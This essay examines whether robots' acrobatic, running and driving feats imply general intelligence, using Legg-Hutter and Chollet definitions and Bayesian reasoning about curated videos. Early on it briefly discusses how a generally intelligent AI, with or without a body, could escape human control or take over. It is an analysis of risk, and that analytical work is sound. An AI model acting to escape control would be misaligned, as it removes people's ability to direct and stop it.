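# Do capable robots imply general intelligence, and does it matter for human control of AI?

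## What people infer from capable robots

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person. Few people have ever used one. Newman (2026) observes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that robotics has no counterpart to ChatGPT that the public can try, so most people know these machines from short videos in which they run, dance, box or turn somersaults. Many viewers take these feats as a sign of general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. Some go further and conclude that machines are close to taking over.

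A one-minute video posted in November 2017 by Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, set the pattern for how people react to capable robots. In it, the company's humanoid Atlas jumped across a series of blocks and finished with a backflip. According to WBEZ's *Back flipping robot is a giant leap for robot kind* (2017), some viewers called it a revelation in robotics and others the beginning of humanity's end. A designer at Vox Media shared the clip with the caption "we dead". Elon Musk replied that in a few years the robot would move too fast to see without a strobe light, and in his next message he called for AI and robotics to be regulated like food, drugs and aircraft, as Space.com's *Elon Musk: Say 'Sweet Dreams,' Humanity* (2017) reported.

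Reactions have changed little since. In February 2026, dozens of humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree Robotics performed a kung fu routine with backflips on China's televised Spring Festival Gala. Daily Dot (2026) quoted one viewer who wrote that the arrival of the Terminator was "closer than you think".

### The inference, step by step

Written out, the viewer's reasoning runs like this:

1. The robot does a backflip.
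2. A backflip needs general intelligence.
3. So the robot has general intelligence.
4. A generally intelligent machine could escape human control.
5. So this robot, or one much like it, could escape human control.

The conclusion follows from premises 1, 2 and 4, though showing that the escape is close would take a further premise about timing. The argument's problems are in its premises, each of which depends on different evidence.

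Seeing the robot do the backflip doesn't show who or what is controlling it. In MIT Technology Review's *Robots Aren't as Smart as You Think* (2017), Angelica Lim, a computer scientist who once wrote AI software for SoftBank's robots, describes an android in an Osaka café that greeted her, took her order and called it out to the barista. The android understood none of this; a person somewhere upstairs was controlling it remotely, which is called teleoperation, and any intelligence it displayed was the operator's. Unitree says its gala robots were fully autonomous, though Daily Dot notes that sceptics doubt it.

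When no person is steering a robot, a policy controls it. A policy is a learned or programmed rule that turns the robot's sensor readings into its next movement, so the claim that a backflip needs general intelligence is a claim about what sort of policy can produce one. The answer may differ between physical skills. Locomotion is moving the whole body, by walking, running, jumping or driving. Manipulation is changing the state of objects, by grasping, folding, inserting or using tools, and dexterity is skill at manipulation, especially with fingers or grippers and varied objects. A policy that can run and dance might be unable to fold a shirt. The telling evidence is transfer, which is whether a skill learned in one setting works on new objects, places or tasks with little or no further training.

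Some newer robots make the question harder because the software that controls them can handle many kinds of tasks. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose AI model trained mainly on text, but it can now also read images and use tools, including robots. A robot-use agent is an LLM that operates a robot as it might operate a computer. If such an agent has general intelligence, the LLM already had it before it was connected to the robot.

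The premise that a generally intelligent machine could escape human control doesn't depend on whether robots can do backflips. Control here means people's ability to direct AI systems and to stop them. In the extreme case, losing it would mean an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's wishes. Whether that could happen depends on AI systems' capabilities and goals, on the safeguards around them, and perhaps on whether they could ever become self-sufficient, meaning able to maintain and expand their own hardware and energy supply without human labour. If a generally intelligent machine could escape control, so could a generally intelligent program with no body, running in a data centre. Refuting the claim that backflips show general intelligence therefore removes one bad reason for worry but doesn't address the better ones.

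### Why one feat persuades

When a person has one skill, we can usually infer that they have many others. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, gives the example of a stranger whose clear street directions lead us to assume she can also explain how to pay on the local bus. Brooks warns that people make the same inference about machines, crediting them with the competence of a person who could perform as well. He describes a program that could label a photo as people playing Frisbee but could not say whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Current LLMs can answer that question, so the example is out of date. His warning holds up better, because the success of a broad system is not evidence that a robot that can do a backflip has other abilities.

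In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, explains why this inference fails. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. A machine's makers can instead write the skill in by hand or train the machine on enormous amounts of data, and in either case much of the intelligence on display is theirs. Atlas fits this description, since WBEZ reported that its acrobatics may have taken hundreds of thousands of hours of human work.

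Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica that a robot arm doing a dance move may simply seem cool, while a humanoid doing the same move invites more misleading assumptions (*The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, 2026).

### Clumsy robots and harmless AI

The claim that physical skill requires general intelligence is easy to confuse with its converse, that general intelligence brings physical skill. Either can be true without the other. For example, any machine able to tie a shoelace might have to be generally intelligent, even if many generally intelligent machines couldn't tie one.

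There are decent reasons to doubt that general intelligence implies a capable robot. Legg and Hutter (2007) remark in *Universal Intelligence* that a young child learns fast and adapts well. Such a child still cannot do many things that an adult does without thought, because practice takes time. A robot is also limited by its body, since it has only certain joints, motors and touch sensors, however intelligent its controller is.

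People also make the opposite mistake to the frightened viewer's and infer from clumsy robots that AI is harmless. They seem to assume the converse, mostly without noticing, that a truly intelligent AI would move well, and so conclude that there is nothing to fear while robots move badly. Digital Trends' *Watch this human-sized robot perform a perfect backflip* contains both mistakes within a few lines, treating first a fall and then a backflip as a guide to the state of AI. The writer recalls scoffing that the robot apocalypse was "a ways off" when Atlas tripped and collapsed on stage some months earlier, but says that after the backflip "we're not laughing anymore".

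A more careful version of this error starts from the narrowness of AI programs instead of the clumsiness of robots. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, argued from the limits of chess programs and image labellers that fears of runaway AI were "not even remotely well grounded". He described the programs of 2015 fairly, but that description can't support his conclusion now. Newman, who is sceptical about robots, writes that LLM-based systems are improving greatly at reasoning, planning and common sense, and that nearly all the visible progress in AI has come in work done inside a computer. That progress could continue for years while robots stay clumsy.

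### Two definitions of general intelligence

Testing the premise that a backflip needs general intelligence requires a definition of the term. Two definitions have shaped the discussion, and they differ on what to measure.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both later senior researchers at Google DeepMind, went through the definitions that psychologists had offered and condensed them into one: intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this mould. The agent's intelligence is then

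Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024. Σ adds up the weighted rewards from every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. The formula therefore defines intelligence as average success across all possible tasks, with simple tasks counting for more.

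Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its V for chess is very high. But chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does nothing useful in the others, so its total is very low. It ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward in which situations, because that learner gets a little reward in almost every environment. A policy that could only do backflips would also score very low, for the same reason.

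The formula has known weaknesses. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the measure is not straightforward to turn into a practical test. The formula gives simple environments more weight on the basis of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects that justification for the weights. Even so, any reasonable weighting would give a low score to a machine that can do only one thing, whether that is playing chess, like Deep Blue, or doing a backflip.

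Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by scoring performance. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it learns new skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (built-in knowledge), its experience (practice or data) and how far the tasks differ from anything it has met. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Skill by itself is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet illustrates this with a deliberately unintelligent machine, a lookup table that finds the stored situation nearest to the present one and repeats the stored response. Given unlimited training data, such a table could master any video game.

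He also offers a scale that is useful for judging robots. The lowest level is local generalization, the ability to handle new examples of a familiar task. The next is broad generalization, the ability to handle unforeseen situations across a whole domain such as housework. His example is a robot that can enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. The level above that, which he calls generality, is the ability to handle entirely new tasks across the range of human experience. On this view, general intelligence is a matter of degree.

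For a robot, the practical difference is whether we count the training its skills required. Suppose a robot can do a thousand household jobs after its makers recorded millions of demonstrations of them. Legg and Hutter's measure would credit it for that breadth, while Chollet would ask how well it does a job outside the thousand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a risk in each approach. Performance definitions can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, and Chollet's can be so tight that the puzzles built to test it measure little except skill at those puzzles.

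### "Capability is not intelligence"

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as broad capability. They treat it as the effect of capacities like reasoning and planning, and don't ask which of those a machine has. Writers on AI safety often use the word in the same way, because human control depends on what a system can do. People often reassure viewers frightened by a robot that capability is not intelligence. That can mean two things, and one of them, that even broad capability is not intelligence, is wrong on this standard usage. Calling a machine that could do nearly any job "merely capable" also doesn't address the safety writers' concern about control.

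The defensible reading is only that a narrow skill is not a general one. A narrow skill is high performance on one task or family of tasks, with little or no ability outside it. Both definitions support this reading, and it is enough to show that the backflip does not imply general intelligence. "Intelligence" is what the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called a suitcase word, one into which people pack many meanings, so it helps to specify the meaning when arguing about robots.

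### How much a demonstration should move a viewer

A backflip implies general intelligence only if a controller without general intelligence has no chance of doing one. Very few feats could meet that test, but a feat that fails it may still be evidence of general intelligence. The standard way to distinguish implication from evidence is Bayes's rule, which multiplies the odds on a hypothesis before an observation by how many times more likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

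The figures in this example are invented. A viewer starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a robot's controller is general, which is a probability of 1%. The robot does a backflip. If engineers can build a narrow controller that does backflips as readily as a general one would, the backflip is equally likely either way, and the odds stay at 1 to 99. The robot then carries out an unrehearsed task in a strange kitchen. If this is 50 times likelier with a general controller, the odds become 50 to 99, and the probability rises to 50 divided by 149, or about 34%. That is a large change from a single observation, but the controller is still about twice as likely to be narrow as general.

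The multiplier depends on how the viewer came to see the feat, and the robot's makers influence this by choosing which skills to show. In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard*, Gordon (2025) reports a warning from Stephanie Zhan of the investment firm Sequoia Capital that viral videos don't reveal how a robot was trained or whether it can work in an uncontrolled setting. Wai-keung Fung, a roboticist writing for The Conversation in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), would rather know whether a robot can deal with an unfamiliar object, whether it can notice its own mistake and recover, and how long it can work before someone has to step in. These observations have a high multiplier, but he doubts that they would make popular videos.

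Makers also choose which attempt to show. Newman warns that a video may contain the one success in 100 tries, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle. Suppose that in the same invented example, the narrow robot succeeds at the kitchen task in 1% of attempts and the general robot in 50%. A witness who watches the only attempt and sees it succeed can use the full multiplier of 50. But if the maker films 100 attempts and posts the best, the narrow robot has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and the general robot is almost certain to. The multiplier drops to about 1.6, and the viewer should put the probability that the robot is general at less than 2%, instead of 34%.

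Public competitions make robots easier to judge because the makers can't discard the failures. Newman watched a handful of videos from the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, where a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, and saw some impressive feats along with "a lot of spectacular failures".

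## The view that physical skill needs no general intelligence

A robot that can run but do little else would be enough to show that running needs no general intelligence. The narrow version of this view covers walking, running and dancing, and the evidence for it is about as strong as any in robotics. The evidence is weaker for a broader version, which covers every physical skill, including those that involve other people and unfamiliar objects.

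### Walking without a brain

A two-legged machine can walk down a gentle slope without a motor, sensor or computer. McGeer (1990) tested one and reported that, once started, it settles into a steady gait much like a person's. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum. The machine gains energy as it descends and loses some whenever a foot hits the ground. It loses more at higher speeds, so it slows down if it is going too fast and speeds up if it is going slightly too slowly.

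The simplest model of this is a wheel without a rim, rolling downhill on the tips of its spokes. Let E be the wheel's energy of motion just after one spoke lands, and G the energy that gravity adds before the next one does. If every landing preserves 70% of the energy, then

E(next) = 0.7 × (E + G)

The wheel settles into a steady roll when E is about 2.33 times G. If a push leaves it with 10% too much energy, the excess falls to 7% after one landing, 4.9% after two and 0.3% after ten. The shape of the machine and the angle of the slope keep the gait steady without a controller.

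Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built a more lifelike version with knees and swinging arms. It stood 85 cm tall, weighed 4.8 kg and walked at 0.51 metres per second down a slope of 3.1 degrees. It used 1.3 watts, all supplied by gravity, which is the rate at which a body of that weight loses potential energy at that speed and slope.

Passive walkers can't climb, turn or stay up after a hard shove, so they show only that the most basic kind of walking needs no controller. Insects show how much a small controller can do. A fruit fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a person's, yet the fly can cross rough ground, escape a swatting hand and land upside down on a ceiling. It also learns a little, for instance to avoid a smell that came with an electric shock. But it would score very low on both Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence and Chollet's.

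Even mammals need little of the brain for stepping itself. Since the early twentieth century, physiologists have cut the spinal cords of cats so that no signal can pass from the brain to the hind legs. With support and some training, the hind legs can still step on a moving treadmill, and they step faster when the belt speeds up. Circuits in the spinal cord produce the rhythm. Without signals from the brain, though, the cat balances poorly and cannot direct its hind legs.

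### How a humanoid learns to dance

None of these walkers dances or does backflips on command. The best evidence that these skills need no general intelligence is the fairly standard method engineers now use to produce them.

The process starts with a recording of a person doing the dance. Software adapts the recording to the robot's different limb lengths and joint movements, producing a table of the angle each joint should have at each moment. Engineers also build a simulated copy of the robot, with the right masses and motor strengths, in a program that calculates what happens when its feet press on the floor.

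The policy is a neural network, usually a small one. About 50 times a second, it takes in the robot's joint angles and speeds, its tilt, and how far through the dance it is, then produces a target angle for every joint. At first these outputs are close to random, and the simulated robot collapses almost at once.

Training improves the policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A simple reward for matching the recording is

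r = exp(−2 × Σ (q − q̂)²)

Here q is the actual angle of a joint in radians, q̂ is its angle in the recording, and Σ adds up the squared differences over all the joints. A perfect match gives a reward of 1. If the robot has 20 joints and each is off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the squared differences add up to 0.2 and the reward is exp(−0.4), or 0.67. If each joint is off by 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees), the sum is 1.8 and the reward falls to 0.03.

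The robot collects this reward at every time step, and the attempt ends if it falls. A ten-second dance has 500 steps, so a robot that stays upright with every joint off by 6 degrees collects 335 points. One that copies the dancer perfectly but falls after two seconds collects 100. Nobody has to write a rule for keeping balance, because a robot that falls loses the rest of the reward. The training program tries small random variations on the policy's movements and adjusts the network to make a movement more likely if more reward than usual followed it. Real systems add other terms to the reward, such as penalties for jerky movement.

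A policy that works in one simulation may fail on the real robot. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* calls this the reality gap and attributes it to the many small details of friction, materials and lighting that simulators leave out. Engineers narrow the gap by varying the simulation from one attempt to the next. They might make the floor slippery, add a kilogram to the torso or delay the motors' response by a few hundredths of a second. A policy that keeps the robot upright across the whole range has a good chance of doing so on the real machine, even if nobody knows its exact friction, mass and delay. Engineers then copy the network onto the robot, often with no further training.

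Simulation makes an enormous amount of practice feasible. 王 (2026) reports in *加速奔跑的,不只是机器人* ("It isn't only the robots that are speeding up") that more than ten thousand virtual robots ran for a total of 27,300 hours to train Tiangong Ultra, a humanoid built in Beijing for running. That is about three years of continuous running, although each virtual robot ran for less than three hours.

The finished policy indirectly encodes how one body responds to its motors, including how far to shift the hips before a kick and when to tuck the legs in a somersault. It also tracks the robot's place in the routine. It contains nothing about the music, the audience or what a dance is for. If someone left a chair on the stage, a robot running a policy like this would carry on with the same movements and hit the chair, unless a separate system stopped it. The policy also could not learn a second dance by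 watching one.

### Whether the intelligence lies in the engineers

The engineers bring plenty of general intelligence to this process. Machines owe their skills largely to people, as Chollet argues, and this supports the view that the robots themselves don't need general intelligence. A physical skill also doesn't always need a general intelligence somewhere in its history. Natural selection produced the fly's flight without any understanding of flight.

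Engineers' share of the work has been shrinking. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild AI, said at a conference in December 2025 (reported by Gordon) that someone very clever used to study each task and program the robot mathematically to do it, whereas robots now learn from experience. Tiangong Omni, a smaller relative of Ultra, was a champion at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. According to Beijing News' *解码机器人赛跑* (2026) ("Decoding the robot races"), it learned in simulation to take corners with its body pitched forward, its knees close to the ground and its arms barely swinging.

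But people still did a lot of the work. Guo Yijie, who leads the development of both robots, said in Beijing News' *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026) that his team gave Ultra stronger joints and tuned its algorithms separately for each event, focusing on acceleration in the 100 metres and cornering in the 400 and 1,500 metres. A system with general running ability, let alone general intelligence, would presumably need less of this. Guo also told Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability*, that the robots train on human motion data and practise getting up after a fall. So when a robot recovers from a mistake, it can look like presence of mind but may be a skill that engineers planned for.

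The training process may have some intelligence, since it can find movements that no engineer had thought of. But it finds them by following a fixed rule over a very large number of attempts, using a reward that people wrote, and in the standard method it ends before the robot performs. An AI system that could also do the engineers' work of choosing the task, building the simulation and writing the reward would be a much better candidate for general intelligence, even if it never controlled a robot.

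### Why an unresponsive floor helps

Dancing is easier for a robot than most housework because, as the robot maker Brian Machado told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026), "the floor doesn't do anything." A controller has to predict what will happen after each possible movement. On a hard, flat floor, nearly everything that matters is the state of the robot's own body, which sensors in the joints and torso measure directly, so a robot can do a whole dance without vision. Pathak made the same point in his conference remarks while showing a video of a robot skipping down a pavement, interacting with nothing but the ground.

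When a robot handles an object, its controller must also account for the object's position, weight, shape and stiffness, few of which the robot's sensors measure directly. Understanding AI gives the example of picking up a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water, which all respond differently. Mistakes in handling can also be harder to correct than mistakes in walking, since a robot can recover from a slightly misplaced foot on its next step but can't undo squeezing an egg too hard.

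This is also why training with random variation works so well for locomotion. Engineers can list in advance most of the ways one floor differs from another, and simulating them all takes little computing power. It's much harder to list the ways a kitchen's contents might differ from those in the simulation. A general ability to cope with novelty would therefore be valuable in a kitchen, though almost useless on a dance floor.

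Responding to a changing world doesn't necessarily require general intelligence, though. The 2026 games introduced table tennis, where the ball comes back, and tug-of-war, where an opponent pulls. An engineer on the team that won the lightweight tug-of-war told 相 (2026), in *Autonomous athletes*, that its robots detected patterns in the opponent's force and adjusted their stance as they pulled. The difficulty comes more from variety than from movement, and tug-of-war is one kind of interaction, under fixed rules, that a team can practise endlessly.

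### The performances of 2026

The newsletter Understanding AI reports that nobody was remotely operating Unitree's robots at the February 2026 Spring Festival Gala, and that in the previous year's routine robots walked stiffly across the stage waving handkerchiefs. That is a great deal of progress in a year. But a rehearsed routine on a flat stage is close to the ideal case for the training method, so the show was impressive without being strong evidence of general intelligence.

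The robot record for the 100-metre sprint fell repeatedly within a week in Beijing. Tiangong Ultra ran the distance in 8.86 seconds on 25 August, and a robot of the same model won the next day's final in 8.64 seconds, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds.

The official winning time a year earlier was 21.50 seconds, but the winner probably took longer. Yu (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*, explains that the organisers multiplied autonomous robots' times by 0.8 to compensate them for racing against remotely controlled machines, and credits the victory to this rule. The fastest remotely controlled finalist finished in 22.08 seconds, so the rule could have decided the race only if 21.50 was the adjusted time. In that case, the winner actually took about 26.9 seconds, and the time for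 an autonomous robot fell by about two-thirds in a year.

The 2026 sprinters ran autonomously in a limited sense. An operator started each robot, which then had to run without human control, according to Beijing News. Beijing Youth Daily's *天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026) confirms that this rule applied to every track event except the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races. To stay in lane, the robots located themselves to within centimetres using a range sensor on the head and a three-dimensional map of the hall that their teams had made beforehand. In 2025 most autonomous robots had followed the painted lines by camera, and many had drifted off course. The new method is better for racing, but it makes the robot more dependent on having a map of the hall in advance.

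Stopping was harder. The robots had become too fast for the operators who used to run behind them, so officials told operators by intercom when to send a stop command and put a padded wall at the end of the 100-metre track. The champion crashed into the wall. AP describes sparks, staff with fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners leaving on stretchers. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the 8.86-second run a significant milestone because balance, impacts and the strain on motors become much harder to manage at speed. But he told ABC News (*A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record at Beijing*, 2026) that the fall raised more meaningful questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

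The obstacle races give a rough idea of how much the flat track helped. Tiangong Omni won the 400 metres for smaller robots in 45.66 seconds. Zhang and Chen report that the same team won the 400-metre obstacle race in 4 minutes 11 seconds, more than five times as long. Some of that difference is the time it takes to get over obstacles, but Guo described the main challenge in that race as controlling the whole body based on what the robot perceives. A robot running on a mapped track can largely avoid that challenge.

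Heat limits many current humanoids as well. In 2025, researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system in which a humanoid copies an operator's posture, and found that the robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use. Understanding AI also cites Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis on the Unitree G1, one of the most common humanoids. He says that a year or two ago the G1 could carry a light box for at most five minutes before needing 30 to 60 minutes of rest, and that it now manages 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest.

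Some humanoids overheat less than others. In April 2026 a robot from the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon in Beijing in under an hour, and several teams told 王 that better heat resistance in the joints had helped. Overheating is a good reason to doubt that a dancing robot could do a day's work, but it is not evidence for or against intelligence, since even a very intelligent controller would overheat the same motors.

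### One learning method, many skills

The strongest challenge to the modest version of the view is that the training method may be general even though each policy it produces is narrow. Much the same combination of simulation, reward and random variation can train a robot to run, to box or to do a backflip.

Guo made a version of this case for his robots when he told Beijing News that running and jumping correspond to two broader abilities: moving to any place a person can reach, and copying any complex movement a person can make. A single policy that could copy any movement on request would be much less narrow than one that had memorised a dance, and the backflip would be a poor guide to how much the robot could do.

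This generality is limited to movement, however. A policy that could copy every human movement still couldn't decide which one a situation called for. The learning method also can't start on a new skill until someone supplies a simulation, a score and usually an example to copy. It is slow by Chollet's standard, because it takes thousands of hours to learn to run.

That last point is less reassuring than it may seem, because a computer can run simulated practice thousands of times faster than real time. If every new skill took as much practice as Tiangong Ultra's running, a thousand skills would take about 27 million simulated hours, and there is no obvious reason a well-funded company couldn't run that many. A system could therefore acquire the breadth that counts toward Legg and Hutter's measure by accumulating skills, even if no single policy were clever.

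For now, a lack of good simulations and rewards is a bigger obstacle than a lack of computing power. It's easy to write a reward for running 100 metres quickly or matching a recorded dance, much harder to write one for tidying a room, and harder still to simulate everything that might be in the room. Companies that train robots to use their hands have therefore relied heavily on human demonstrations. Agility Robotics' humanoid carries containers in warehouses, and Figure AI's robots work on assembly lines. Scientific American observes that engineers give such machines one job in a clearly defined space. This would be expected if the method applies broadly but each application still takes a lot of human work.

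### A specialist in open streets

Driverless cars are a harder case for both sides. A car in city traffic has to deal with cyclists, double-parked vans and pedestrians who change their minds, on streets that nobody has arranged for it and among people who respond to what it does. One might expect such an open-ended skill to need general intelligence.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, uses a specialist system to drive its cars. They crash less than human drivers do, at least in the environment where the company operates them, according to Understanding AI. Yet the system can't load the car's boot. Driving is surely a physical skill, so a machine can exceed typical human performance at such a skill in a busy, unscripted world without being able to do much else.

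The record has limits, however. Real streets produce an enormous number of rare, odd situations, which Understanding AI considers perhaps the biggest remaining difficulty. Waymo also employs remote staff who can advise a car when its software is uncertain how to proceed, so humans supply a little of the judgement in those situations.

Waymo's cars failed at that boundary in November 2026, when three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to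 Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (2026). Its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

A few incidents don't show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall. People drive into roadworks too, and a system can be much safer than people on average while failing in a few situations that most people would read correctly. It is more revealing that the failures recurred. Technopolis News reports that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective steps, and the regulator found that the pattern persisted. A person who had temporarily lost their licence for driving into a closed work zone would probably not need six months of engineering to avoid doing it again, and Chollet's definition is meant to capture this kind of difference.

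Waymo also shows how slow the specialist route can be. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led the Google project that became Waymo, said that he and his team were committed to making sure his 11-year-old son, who would be old enough for a driving licence in about four and a half years, would never need one. More than a decade later, driverless taxis still operate in only a limited number of American cities, even though they drive on mapped roads with painted lanes and a shared set of rules.

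## The view that human-level dexterity needs general intelligence

Specialist systems can already run, dance and drive, so people who think physical skill needs general intelligence mostly base their case on the use of hands. Robots have had more trouble with everyday handling of objects than with acrobatics. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks they have taken on. Brooks counts handling objects among the hard problems on the way to superintelligence and gives the example of pulling his car keys out of a pocket without looking.

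The argument that human-level dexterity needs general intelligence has to be that people can do so many different tasks with their hands that only general intelligence could match them all. An ordinary adult can open a jar of an unfamiliar design, steady a wobbly table with folded card and fish a ring out of a drain, without having rehearsed any of these jobs. The difficulty of a skill isn't enough to show that it needs general intelligence. Dividing one fifty-digit number by another is hard for people, but a very simple program can do it.

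### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

In July 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted in PC World that no robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) traces one of the best-known tests of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to this remark.

The test came out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives the rules. The robot starts at the front door of a house whose occupant has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the coffee, make a cup the way the occupant likes it and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

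The argument that making coffee in any home tests general intelligence is partly economic. A robot's makers could store a description of every coffee maker on the market, but programming the hand movements for each one, in every cramped kitchen and with every kind of jar and scoop, would cost far too much. If they only wanted coffee, they would do better to build a coffee maker into the robot. On this argument, the only affordable way to pass the test is to build a robot that can learn household chores in general. A ten-year-old could probably make coffee in most homes after a week of practice in a variety of them.

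*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) included the test among seven milestones on the way to human-level AI. In this version, the robot has to improvise. For example, it should be able to work out that a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator doesn't. Adams and colleagues also recognised that a developer could cheat on any list of tasks by writing a separate narrow program for each and adding a simple switch to select the right one. The unfamiliar house is meant to prevent this because, in the words of the Foresight Institute post, the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them".

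It's not clear that passing the coffee task would show general intelligence. Chollet's scale places the task one level below generality, because a robot could cope with any kitchen and still be unable to learn anything outside housework. Failing would not show much either, because a generally intelligent controller with clumsy grippers would fail often. If making the coffee takes 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 97% of the time, it will finish only about 54% of its attempts, even with a perfect plan.

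Robots have recently made some progress on the "unfamiliar house" part of the test. The humanoid maker Figure reported in September 2026 that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed only 9%. So more data produced much of the transfer that the test's designers expected to come from general learning ability. But the chores were known in advance, and a 44% failure rate would be high for a child.

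### Whether robot tasks measure intelligence at all

*Robo Habilis*, an October 2009 post from the Foresight Institute, is named after *Homo habilis*, the "handy man" among early human species. It presents coffee-making as an example of skill with tools and a small part of a much larger test that the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005. Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. His sample included dishwasher, roofer's helper and home health aide, but also paralegal, proofreader and geographer.

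A reader named Tim Tyler objected that controlling a robot is a different problem from being intelligent. He wrote that building and testing machines is slow, and that games and puzzles are purer tests. Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?* responds that AI researchers had already tried this approach and been misled by it. By the end of the 1960s they had programs that could solve calculus problems and intelligence-test puzzles, and they expected the rest of the mind to follow within a decade or two. Then they found they couldn't get a machine to recognise a dog in a picture, which any toddler can do.

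The author compared the mind to a company in which conscious thought is the head office and sees only summaries of what happens elsewhere. Early AI, in this comparison, had built a head office without any factories. Other researchers objected that a blind paraplegic is still intelligent. The author agreed, but replied that such a person's brain still contains the machinery that evolved to control a body and interpret its senses. On this view, intelligence requires that machinery but not the body itself. People form most of their abstract concepts by analogy with what they learned from physically interacting with the world.

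That is a better argument than the claim that a machine must have a body, but two of its examples have proved wrong. Recognising a dog in a picture turned out not to need general intelligence. Within a few years of the post, image classifiers that could do little else were doing it well. The author also predicted that a machine would never be as fluent in English as a human unless it had similar machinery for controlling hands, since language and manual skill overlap in the brain. LLMs are now fluent in English without that machinery.

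Tyler was not entirely right either. Legg and Hutter's measure counts success in every kind of environment, so it would be arbitrary to exclude those that involve handling objects such as cups. But a robot's success at a task also depends on its motors, sensors and grip. Nilsson's test partly avoids this problem by counting jobs of all kinds. A system with no body could earn a high score as a paralegal and proofreader, even though it would score nothing as a dishwasher.

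Experts have also misjudged which test is harder. In 2013 MIRI wrote that a rival test, in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree, was probably more demanding than making coffee. AI systems can now do much of the academic work for a degree, but robots still cannot reliably do housework in a stranger's home.

### Bodies as the route to intelligence

Rodney Brooks built his early career on a stronger claim, that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. He called this the physical grounding hypothesis in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). There he argued against the usual approach to AI, in which a program reasons over symbols such as "box" and "banana" and a separate system is supposed to connect them to real boxes and bananas. He thought a grounded system would need few internal descriptions, because it could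 look at the world whenever it needed to know something.

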